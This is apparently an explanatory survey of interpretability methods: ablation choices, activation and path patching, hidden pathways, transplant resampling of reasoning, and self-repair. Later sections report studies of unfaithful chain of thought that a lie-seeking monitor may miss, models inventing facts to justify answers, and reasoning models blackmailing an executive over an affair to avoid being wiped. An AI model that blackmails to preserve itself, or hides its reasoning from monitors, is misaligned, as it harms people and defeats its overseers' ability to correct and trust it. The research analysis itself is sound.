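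No total ablation has a lower expected loss than the best constant. In a total ablation, the replacement doesn't depend on the input, so the expected loss is an average of the losses that different constants would cause, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. If another total ablation does worse, lost information can't explain the difference, because the constant also gives the model no information about the input. Optimal ablation gives the less damaging answer in both examples. The optimal constant is 0 in the log-odds example, the same as the mean, and +1 or −1 in the squaring example, which leaves the result at 1.

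The extra damage can be large. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation, 18% of that from resample ablation and 11% of that from zero ablation. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which uses matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

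Whether researchers should exclude spoofing depends on what they want to know. Optimal ablation estimates how well the rest of the model could do without the component's information. The 2.72 nats in the example measure how strongly the model acts on that information when it is wrong, which may matter more to someone who wants to find out what controls the output.

The optimal constant also has a weakness. Training sets it according to its effect on the output, and it may be a value that the component never produces. It contains no information about a particular input, but it might change how the other components process that input.

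### Do conclusions about circuits depend on the choice?

A circuit is the set of components, or connections between components, that researchers say carries out a task. They normally test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still does the task, so the choice of ablation affects most of the model at once. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, the lowest loss Li and Janson found under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

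The choice of ablation also changes how good an existing circuit looks. Other researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under optimal ablation, Li and Janson's search found a circuit of the same size with 29% less loss. Under the other ablations, it found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the handmade one. Li and Janson see this as further evidence of spoofing, since the handmade circuit came from a detailed study of the model and should contain most of the important parts. Their argument is weaker if the handmade circuit is missing many of those parts.

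A finding can also disappear. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five small Pythia models. They built the sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and found different circuits for each. To check whether the differences mattered, they started with the connections shared by all five conditions, added those specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

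The table shows how much more the additional connections helped their own band than the other bands, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Resample ablation | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, but it almost vanished under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues infer that the advantage came from resample ablation, not from a difference in how the models process rare and common words.

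The evidence for that inference is weak. Zero ablation left the three largest models barely able to do the task, and the additional connections raised their accuracy by less than half a percentage point on any band, so the gains could not differ much between bands. Mean ablation impaired the models less, and under it the advantage in the three largest models was two to four times as large as under resample ablation. That advantage wasn't statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that there was none. The clearest evidence for the inference comes from Pythia-160M, where the connections still raised accuracy by 12.7 points under zero ablation and helped every band equally.

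Their broader conclusion, that different-looking circuits do much the same job, holds up better when the ablation method changes. The connections benefited other bands 81–97% as much as their own band under resample ablation, and 66–96% as much under mean ablation.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a case where the choice between zero and mean ablation made little difference. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with up to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task about as much as ablating its own. With one circuit-finding method, the gap between the two drops was only 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation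 of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80–0.86.

This agreement covers only two ablations, both of which insert constants. Li and Subramani didn't test resample ablation, and they changed how they tested the circuits but not how they found them. Together, the two studies suggest that broad patterns tend to hold when the ablation changes, while a difference of two percentage points may not.

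### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Resample ablation inserts only values that a component really produces, but these may not fit the other activations in the run. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose values, plotted as a point, never fall outside a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. The point is $(r,0)$ on one input and $(0,r)$ on another. If a researcher combines the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second, the result is $(r,r)$. No input produces this point, because its distance from the origin is $\sqrt{2}\,r$, about 41% more than the radius.

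Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping individual neurons in this way will eventually produce such points for any shape of natural region except a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each neuron can take any of its values regardless of the others.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when an attention head's output from a sentence about Mary enters a residual stream that otherwise comes from a sentence about Susan. Causal scrubbing draws all the supposedly irrelevant inputs to a given component from the same other text. This keeps those activations consistent with one another, but doesn't make them consistent with the activations left in place. Resampling text avoids the problem because the model computes every activation from a single text, even if an off-policy edit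 has made that text odd.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far altered activations strayed from natural ones under three popular techniques:

- adding the average difference between two classes of input to an activation;
- rebuilding an activation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes it as a combination of a few features;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in an activation that represent some variable and swaps only those.

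With all three, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural activations differed from each other. The researchers didn't measure zero, mean or resample ablation, but their proof does cover resample ablation of individual neurons.

An unnatural activation isn't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call its divergence from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer uses only the sign of a value, changing the value from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other values. They call the divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the model that stays inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention.

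They give a small example with two classes of input. One unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\,h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$ from four values. Class A produces the values (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), so the unit always outputs 0. If a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the values from the first class B input, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and the unit outputs 0.5. That output alone makes the model classify the input as A. The researcher would think they had found how the model recognises class A, but the model never uses this unit for natural inputs.

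A pathway can also go undetected in an experiment and change the model's answer in another context. Which pathway an intervention uses may not matter if the claim is only that the intervention can control the output.

### Detecting the wrong mechanism

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions work through hidden pathways, so a method for detecting them can't be checked. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway has a threshold just above the highest value reached on any test prompt, so it stays inactive on all of them. If an intervention produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

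In one task the model chose between "is" and "are", and in the other between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, most of which changed an activation so that the model would give the other answer. They tested whether detectors could pick out the successes that depended on a planted pathway. The scores below are how often a detector rated such a success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all models and both tasks.

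| Detector | Some neurons leave their natural range | Every neuron stays within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards natural combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations, the obvious way to detect false successes, often did worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest this is because a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while genuine successes often need larger changes.

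Their own detector runs the model again after the intervention, but keeps each neuron's activation in the later feed-forward layers within the range seen on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the intervention depended on unnatural activity. The measure is inexact because later layers sometimes compensate for these limits.

The right-hand column covers pathways that spread their influence over 128 neurons, keeping each neuron within its natural range but producing an unnatural combination of values, as with the point $(r,r)$. Clamping individual neurons often misses these pathways. Comparing whole sets of neurons with natural combinations usually works better, but it was no better than chance on the pronoun task in the largest model.

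Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models, with no planted pathways. One intervention, a form of resample ablation, replaced the residual stream at one token with its value from a prompt that differed only in the relevant variable, such as singular or plural. None of its successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring for ablation with closely matched prompts, but it provides little evidence about unnatural combinations, because on the planted pathways the test caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their range and at most 2.6% when they didn't.

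Optimised interventions carry a greater risk of working through hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. The training rewarded the intended answer, and the planted pathway was often the easiest way to get it. Optimal ablation also searches for activations that produce a desired output, so its constants could work through hidden pathways in the same way, though neither Liu and Chen nor Li and Janson tested this. A possible remedy is to penalise unnatural activity in later layers during training. Liu and Chen tried this only on GPT-2, where it cut the share of DAS successes that came mainly through planted pathways from nearly all to less than 5%.

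## What does activation patching measure, and what is its counterpart in text?

Activation patching measures how much of the difference between a model's outputs on two prompts passes through one part of the model. The result depends on the choice of prompts and on which one supplies the copied activation. The counterpart in text is transplant resampling, which moves a piece of reasoning from one prompt to another and lets the model continue.

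### One pair of prompts

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through an example of the indirect object task with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the right answer is "John". The experiment has four steps:

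1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save (cache) its activations.
2. Start a run on the corrupted prompt. At one layer and one token, overwrite the residual stream with the saved copy.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Score the output by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary".

Suppose the score is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and +1.5 after the patch. The patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points between the two prompts, or 75%. The researcher repeats the experiment for every layer and token to map where the difference between the prompts affects the score.

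In the early layers, only a patch at the name just before "gave" restores "Mary", since that is the only token that differs. At layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the last token, where the model makes its prediction, without appearing at any token in between. The map shows where the information about the repeated name is, but not what the model does with it. As Nanda points out, the model might detect that the name is a repeat and pass that fact on, or it might pass on the name itself and only later rule out any earlier name that matches it. Both mechanisms would produce the same map.

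The score doesn't change with anything that raises both names equally, such as a component that only predicts that a name comes next. But it still includes GPT-2 small's fixed bias of about one logit towards "John", which is a third of the total difference on this prompt. Averaging over a second pair with the names' roles reversed removes this bias.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching can detect only components that respond to what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If the corrupted prompt is the same phrase in Italian, patching finds where the model represents the language. If the corrupted prompt names the Louvre instead, patching finds where the model represents the landmark and recalls its location. If one prompt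 ends with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of", patching finds what determines which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

The table applies this to the example with John and Mary, whose names appear in the order John, Mary, John.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the answer, and whether it came first or second | Components that track the answer's name or its position |
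| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position | Components that track the name only |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, and no name is repeated | Components that track names, positions or repetition |

None of these prompts would show how the model recognises that the sentence needs a name, because the sentence needs one in every row.

### Isolating one route

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. If patching head A changes the output, A may act through a later head B, or it may act on the output directly while B takes A's signal as input and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary patching can't distinguish these two arrangements.

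Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed path patching to separate them. To test the route from A to B, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A's output from the corrupted prompt, holding every other attention head at its clean value. Save the input that B now receives.
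3. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only B's input, and let the layers after B respond.

Wang and colleagues used this to work backwards from GPT-2 small's output on the task with two names. Their corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. In the later layers, they found three heads that directly raised the right name's score by copying the name to the output, and two that directly lowered it. They called the first three name movers. They then searched for heads that influenced the name movers' attention and found four that shifted it away from the repeated name. Continuing in this way, they identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

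Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream that carries the input past both, the output is

$$G=f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

In normal operation, all four copies of $x$ are equal. Setting only $x_3$ to the corrupted input tests the route through both layers.

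Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. The clean output is $9+2+1=12$. Corrupting $x_3$ alone lowers the output to $1+2+1=4$, so the route from $f_0$ through $f_1$ contributes 8. Corrupting $x_1$ alone lowers it to 10, so the direct route from $f_0$ to the output contributes 2. An ordinary patch of $f_0$ corrupts both $x_1$ and $x_3$, so it shows the total drop of 10 but not how much each route contributes.

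The same method can test a claim about many routes by corrupting every route that should not matter if the claim is true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model this way. The account scored 28%, where 0% means doing no better than the claim that the induction heads are irrelevant, so it left much of the behaviour unexplained, as it had under causal scrubbing. The score rose to 49% when they allowed for the ways in which first-layer heads process the current token.

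### Two directions, two quantities

Nanda's example copies clean activations into a corrupted run, which is called denoising. Wang and colleagues copied corrupted activations into a clean run, which is called noising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the component is necessary to maintain that behaviour.

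Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out what each direction estimates. Let $Y(a)$ be the score on the clean prompt $a$ and $Y(a')$ the score on the corrupted prompt $a'$. Let $Y(a',M(a))$ be the score when component $M$ has its clean activation in a corrupted run, and $Y(a,M(a'))$ the score when it has its corrupted activation in a clean run. Then

$$\text{denoising}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')$$

$$\text{noising}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))$$

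Denoising estimates the pure indirect effect, which is the effect that passes through $M$ while everything that bypasses $M$ stays corrupted. Noising estimates the same effect plus an interaction:

$$\text{interaction}=Y(a)-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a')$$

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It can arise for any component of a language model, because the residual stream carries information around the component to later layers, which combine that information with the component's output.

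The pure indirect effect is what the first section called the indirect effect, which was 30 points in the example of a hint and a sentence. Noising in that example means keeping the hinted prompt but replacing the sentence with the one written without the hint. This lowers the answer's probability by 60 points, of which 30 are the pure indirect effect and 30 are the interaction.

Two small circuits show how much the result of patching can depend on its direction. In the first circuit, component C outputs 1 if A and B are both on. In the second, C outputs 1 if at least one of them is on. The clean prompt turns both A and B on, the corrupted prompt turns both off, and the researcher patches only A.

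| | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A turned on | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run with A turned off | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of denoising A | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of noising A | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

A researcher who only denoises would miss A in the AND gate, and one who only noises would miss it in the OR gate.

Real attention heads show both patterns. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising the strongest name mover raised the logit difference by 2.58, while noising it lowered the difference by only 0.29. For an induction head that helps to detect the repeated name, the effects were 0.02 for denoising and 1.08 for noising. Restoring that head alone in a corrupted run has little effect because the heads that use its signal are still working from the corrupted prompt. The sign of the interaction doesn't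 reliably indicate the type of circuit. The two heads that push towards the wrong name also have a positive interaction, because they do more harm in the corrupted run than in the clean one.

Denoising can also succeed on a component that only combines the results of earlier ones, so success doesn't mean that the component does the whole computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the head alone has no effect, but denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, because the neuron's saved activation already contains the head's contribution from the clean run.

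### When the rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components and then study the highest-ranked ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of attention heads that noising and denoising produce. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a verb agree with its subject | One word, from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
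| Choosing between two names | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Choosing between two names | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Choosing between two names | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Giving a later year | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Giving a later year | The starting year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

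The rankings agree best when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the size of the interaction can't exceed the product of how far the component's activation moves between the prompts, how far the rest of the residual stream moves, and how sharply the later layers curve in that region. If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero. Otherwise, it tends to shrink faster than the pure indirect effect as the prompts become more alike. For example, if the output is the component's value times the bypass's value, halving the change in each value halves the pure indirect effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter.

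Patching between very similar prompts can miss parts of the circuit, though. When the two names trade places, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so patching can't find the heads that detect repetition. Noising would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26 with those prompts, but it ranks one of them second with three unrelated names. The rankings in the first case agree partly because the experiment is narrower.

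Neither direction is better in general. With three unrelated names, noising ranks all nine of the circuit's heads that detect and locate the repeated name in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there. But noising ranks several heads that copy the right name much lower than denoising does. Running both directions takes about twice as much compute and shows which components depend heavily on context.

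The scores for single components also don't sum to the effect of patching those components together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising all 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help when the circuit works and push towards the wrong name when it doesn't.

These problems can go unnoticed in tests on artificial models. Some benchmarks for patching methods use small models that researchers compiled from programs, so that the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and prompt pair tested. A method that ranks components correctly in these models may still fail on a trained language model.

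### Moving reasoning between prompts

Macar and colleagues applied the idea of patching to written reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. After drawing 100 responses with the hint and 100 without it, they selected 40 questions for which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then carried out three steps for every sentence in it:

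1. Cut off the chain of thought after that sentence.
2. Put the remaining beginning into a prompt with the same question but no hint.
3. Draw 100 rollouts and record how many end in the hinted answer.

The model can't see the hint during these rollouts, so the hint can influence them only through the transplanted sentences. In activation patching terms, this is denoising, with the hinted prompt as the clean prompt. It doesn't measure the interaction, which is any extra effect the sentences have when the hint is also in the prompt.

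The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain of thought, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. A model without the hint therefore often continued toward the hinted answer when given the transplanted reasoning. Macar and colleagues also found that the word "Wait", which often introduces a recheck of an earlier step, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

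The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because every selected chain ends in the hinted answer. Suppose a model answers B in 10% of runs without a hint. If a researcher cut one of the runs that answered B at successive sentences and resampled, the share of B would also climb from 10% to nearly 100%. A fair control would apply the same procedure to reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint, and compare the two curves. Estimating the hint's average indirect effect would also require transplanting hinted reasoning that ended in other answers.

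Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the experiment on medical questions with the same model. They compared two kinds of misleading sentence in the prompt, an invented clinical finding that supported a wrong option and a bare assertion that the option was correct. For each kind, they selected 20 chains of thought that reached the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each chain at every fourth sentence and sampled 30 answers at each cut.

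With the invented finding, the typical chain of thought reached the point where half of the answers were wrong after 35% of its length, compared with 72% for the bare assertion. Invented evidence seems to influence the reasoning early, while an asserted answer has most of its influence near the end. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that they had no control with reasoning from unaltered prompts, so the late rise may partly reflect when the model normally settles on an answer. The difference between the two kinds of sentence is harder to explain this way, unless the model normally settles earlier on the questions chosen for the invented findings.

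### Biased reasoning or justification after the fact?

Macar and colleagues call the pattern in their experiment "nudged reasoning". Writing a chain of thought involves many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a step, and a hint can influence each of them without appearing in the text. An earlier post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, argues that the resulting text can look plausible even to someone checking for logical errors. On this view, no sentence in the reasoning is a lie, so a monitor that looks for lies may find nothing.

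The competing view is that the model adopts the hinted answer at the start and then writes a justification for it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer evidence in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that models can settle on an answer this early. They trained simple classifiers to predict the final answers of five small models from their activations just before the reasoning began. On three of the four kinds of yes-or-no questions tested, the classifiers nearly always scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the fourth, logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped the models most, the scores were only 0.69 to 0.88.

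Cox and colleagues also shifted the models' activations towards the opposite answer, which often made the models switch to that answer. Some models then invented facts to support it. One justified a wrong answer about sport by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The shift was applied at every token of the response, so it could have altered the reasoning as well as any answer formed beforehand. These models were also not trained to reason at length. In a test on a model that was trained to do so, the same intervention seldom flipped the answer.

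Transplant resampling alone can't decide between the two views. A justification written to support B would also move a model that hadn't seen the hint toward B, and a model whose answer is already fixed would be less likely to write "Wait". Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit the view of reasoning as justification. They prefer their own account partly because hints like these fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. That suggests that models don't simply adopt whatever answer a hint gives, but it is weak evidence about the selected cases, in which the hint did work.

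Even if a model leans towards an answer from the start, the text can still change that answer. In tests by Cox and colleagues, replacing the reasoning with a misleading version flipped more than half of the answers to questions about historical anachronisms, although the models could usually answer these questions without reasoning.

How much of a hint's effect goes through the text also depends on the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the hint stated the answer in the prompt's metadata, and generally smaller when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the right options in example questions. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the reasoning written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed.

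### How far the analogy goes

Patching and transplanting both insert an intermediate result from one run into another, leaving the rest of the second run's input unchanged. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the reasoning and one that bypasses it, which correspond to the routes through and around a patched component. Like patching, transplanting can go in either direction, and putting unhinted reasoning into a hinted prompt would be equivalent to noising.

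Unlike activation patching, a transplant moves only the words. When the model first wrote the reasoning, the activations at each token could also contain information that attention heads had copied from the hint. After the transplant, the model computes new activations for those words from a prompt with no hint. If the hint had influenced the answer through the old activations and not through the choice of words, transplant resampling would miss that influence, but patching those activations could detect it. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) flipped some answers by patching activations at reasoning tokens, so answers do depend on them.

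Transplanted reasoning is also the model's own output, but it comes from a different prompt. Unlike many patched combinations of activations, it is a possible input. However, the model might have been unlikely to write it without the hint. Off-policy sentences often have weak effects, so the experiment may understate the effect these sentences have in their original setting.

The model can also correct transplanted text. After a patch, other heads sometimes compensate, but only the remaining layers can do so before the next token. After a transplant, the model may write hundreds of sentences, and it can reject the earlier text in any of them. If few rollouts from an early cut end in the hinted answer, either the transplanted sentences contained little bias or the model corrected it later. Forcing an answer right at the cut would help distinguish these cases, because the model would have to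 answer before writing any correction.

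## What if the model makes up for what was removed?

A model can often make up for a change, so a cause can look unimportant when a researcher removes it on its own. If the researcher removes an idea from the text, the model may write it again a few sentences later. Inside the model, other components may do the work of an ablated one. Changing one thing at a time also misleads when two steps cause a failure only in combination, because each step can then seem to be the only cause.

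### Ideas that come back

Suppose a model threatens an executive after writing "His affair gives me leverage." A researcher resamples from just before that sentence, and the model summarises another email instead. Counterfactual importance is calculated by checking only this first replacement, so the idea counts as removed. But if the model mentions the affair again three sentences later and makes the same threat, the idea scores close to zero even if the threat depends on it.

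Macar and colleagues measure how persistently an idea returns:

1. Cut the chain of thought just before the target sentence and let the model write the rest again.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has returned. Add one to the count, cut just before the matching sentence and resample from there.
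4. Stop when the closest match falls below the threshold, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. High resilience shows that the rest of the text keeps leading the model back to the idea, but the idea may not affect the outcome, since a model can keep restating a fact it never uses. Long rollouts tend to raise the count because they give the model more chances to write something similar.

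To measure the effect, Macar and colleagues use only rollouts in which the idea stays away. Their counterfactual++ importance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

where $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of a new rollout, and $A'_{S_i}$ and $A_{S_i}$ are the outcomes without and with the original sentence. The basic score applies the condition only to $T_i$.

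### What permanent absence selects for

The longer condition selects rollouts by all their later sentences, so it can favour rollouts that were already heading for a different outcome. Selecting rollouts by their first sentence alone avoids this problem because it is equivalent to inserting that sentence.

Suppose half of the rollouts drift towards threats and half towards a polite appeal. Blackmail follows in 80% of the threatening rollouts and 10% of the polite ones, whether or not they contain the idea under study. The idea therefore has no effect, and the overall blackmail rate is 45%. However, the idea returns in 90% of the threatening rollouts and only 10% of the polite ones. Among the rollouts without it, nine in ten are polite, so the blackmail rate is

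$$0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.1=0.17$$

The score compares 17% with 45% and comes to about 0.18 nats, for an idea that makes no difference.

Redrawing only the sentence that restates the idea would avoid this bias, because a rollout that had drifted towards threats would continue without the idea. The resilience procedure does roughly this, since it keeps the text before each point where the idea returns. Macar and colleagues use it to find the rollouts for their score, so the bias may be smaller than in the example. But the formula doesn't rule it out, and chains in which the idea keeps returning until the last round can't contribute to the score.

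### Did talk of survival cause the blackmail?

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to the blackmail scenario, in which an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe the model. They tested four reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts for every sentence.

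GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, professional appeals and acceptance. It also labelled the sentences by their function in the reasoning, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation. A typical self-preservation sentence was "My primary goal is survival."

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher, including one proposing an email making clear to the executive that his affair would come out.

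The high score for planning is partly built into the measure, because a rollout with no sentence resembling a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat. The low score for self-preservation doesn't come from the same overlap, since a model can easily make a threat without mentioning survival. If rollouts that don't mention survival also tend to be milder, selecting them would have raised that score. The labelling also pushed the score upward, because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation.

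The scores are still surprisingly small, well below the roughly 0.01 nats that chance alone produces between two sets of 100 rollouts. Smoothing or pooling the counts may explain this. Alternatively, nearly all rollouts around these sentences may have ended in blackmail, in which case the sentences made no difference to the outcome.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it isn't definitive evidence about whether self-preservation occurs in current models. Their method examines only the text, which may not match what the model represents internally. They still consider the result suggestive, because a model facing a complicated situation often has to write down its goals to act on them. In their conference abstract, they conclude more firmly that the sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail".

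That conclusion is only about the sentences the model writes, and a model could act on a motive it never writes down. The emails announcing the wipe stay in the prompt, so the model can still respond to the threat however often a researcher removes its remarks about survival. Testing the motive would require changing the emails, for example by removing the planned wipe but keeping the affair. The study also covers only one scenario, and the sentences might matter more in another.

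### Self-repair inside the model

Wang and colleagues found the same problem in activations. Ablating all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the original name movers, while the others behaved differently in the intact model, for instance by copying both names equally.

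Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This is the negative interaction of an OR gate, in which either input is enough.

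The effect also occurs outside this task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared two measures of each layer's importance: how much it directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, and how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most layers and prompts, the second was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

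When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in the Chinchilla model, a later attention layer often contributed more to the preferred token's logit. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push that logit down, also pushed it down less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues named the first change the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The general term for such compensation is self-repair. Wang and colleagues had suggested that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

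Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating single heads in several models. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Many later heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

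Part of self-repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation scales the rest up by 2%. The logit becomes $1.02\times14.5=14.79$, so it falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

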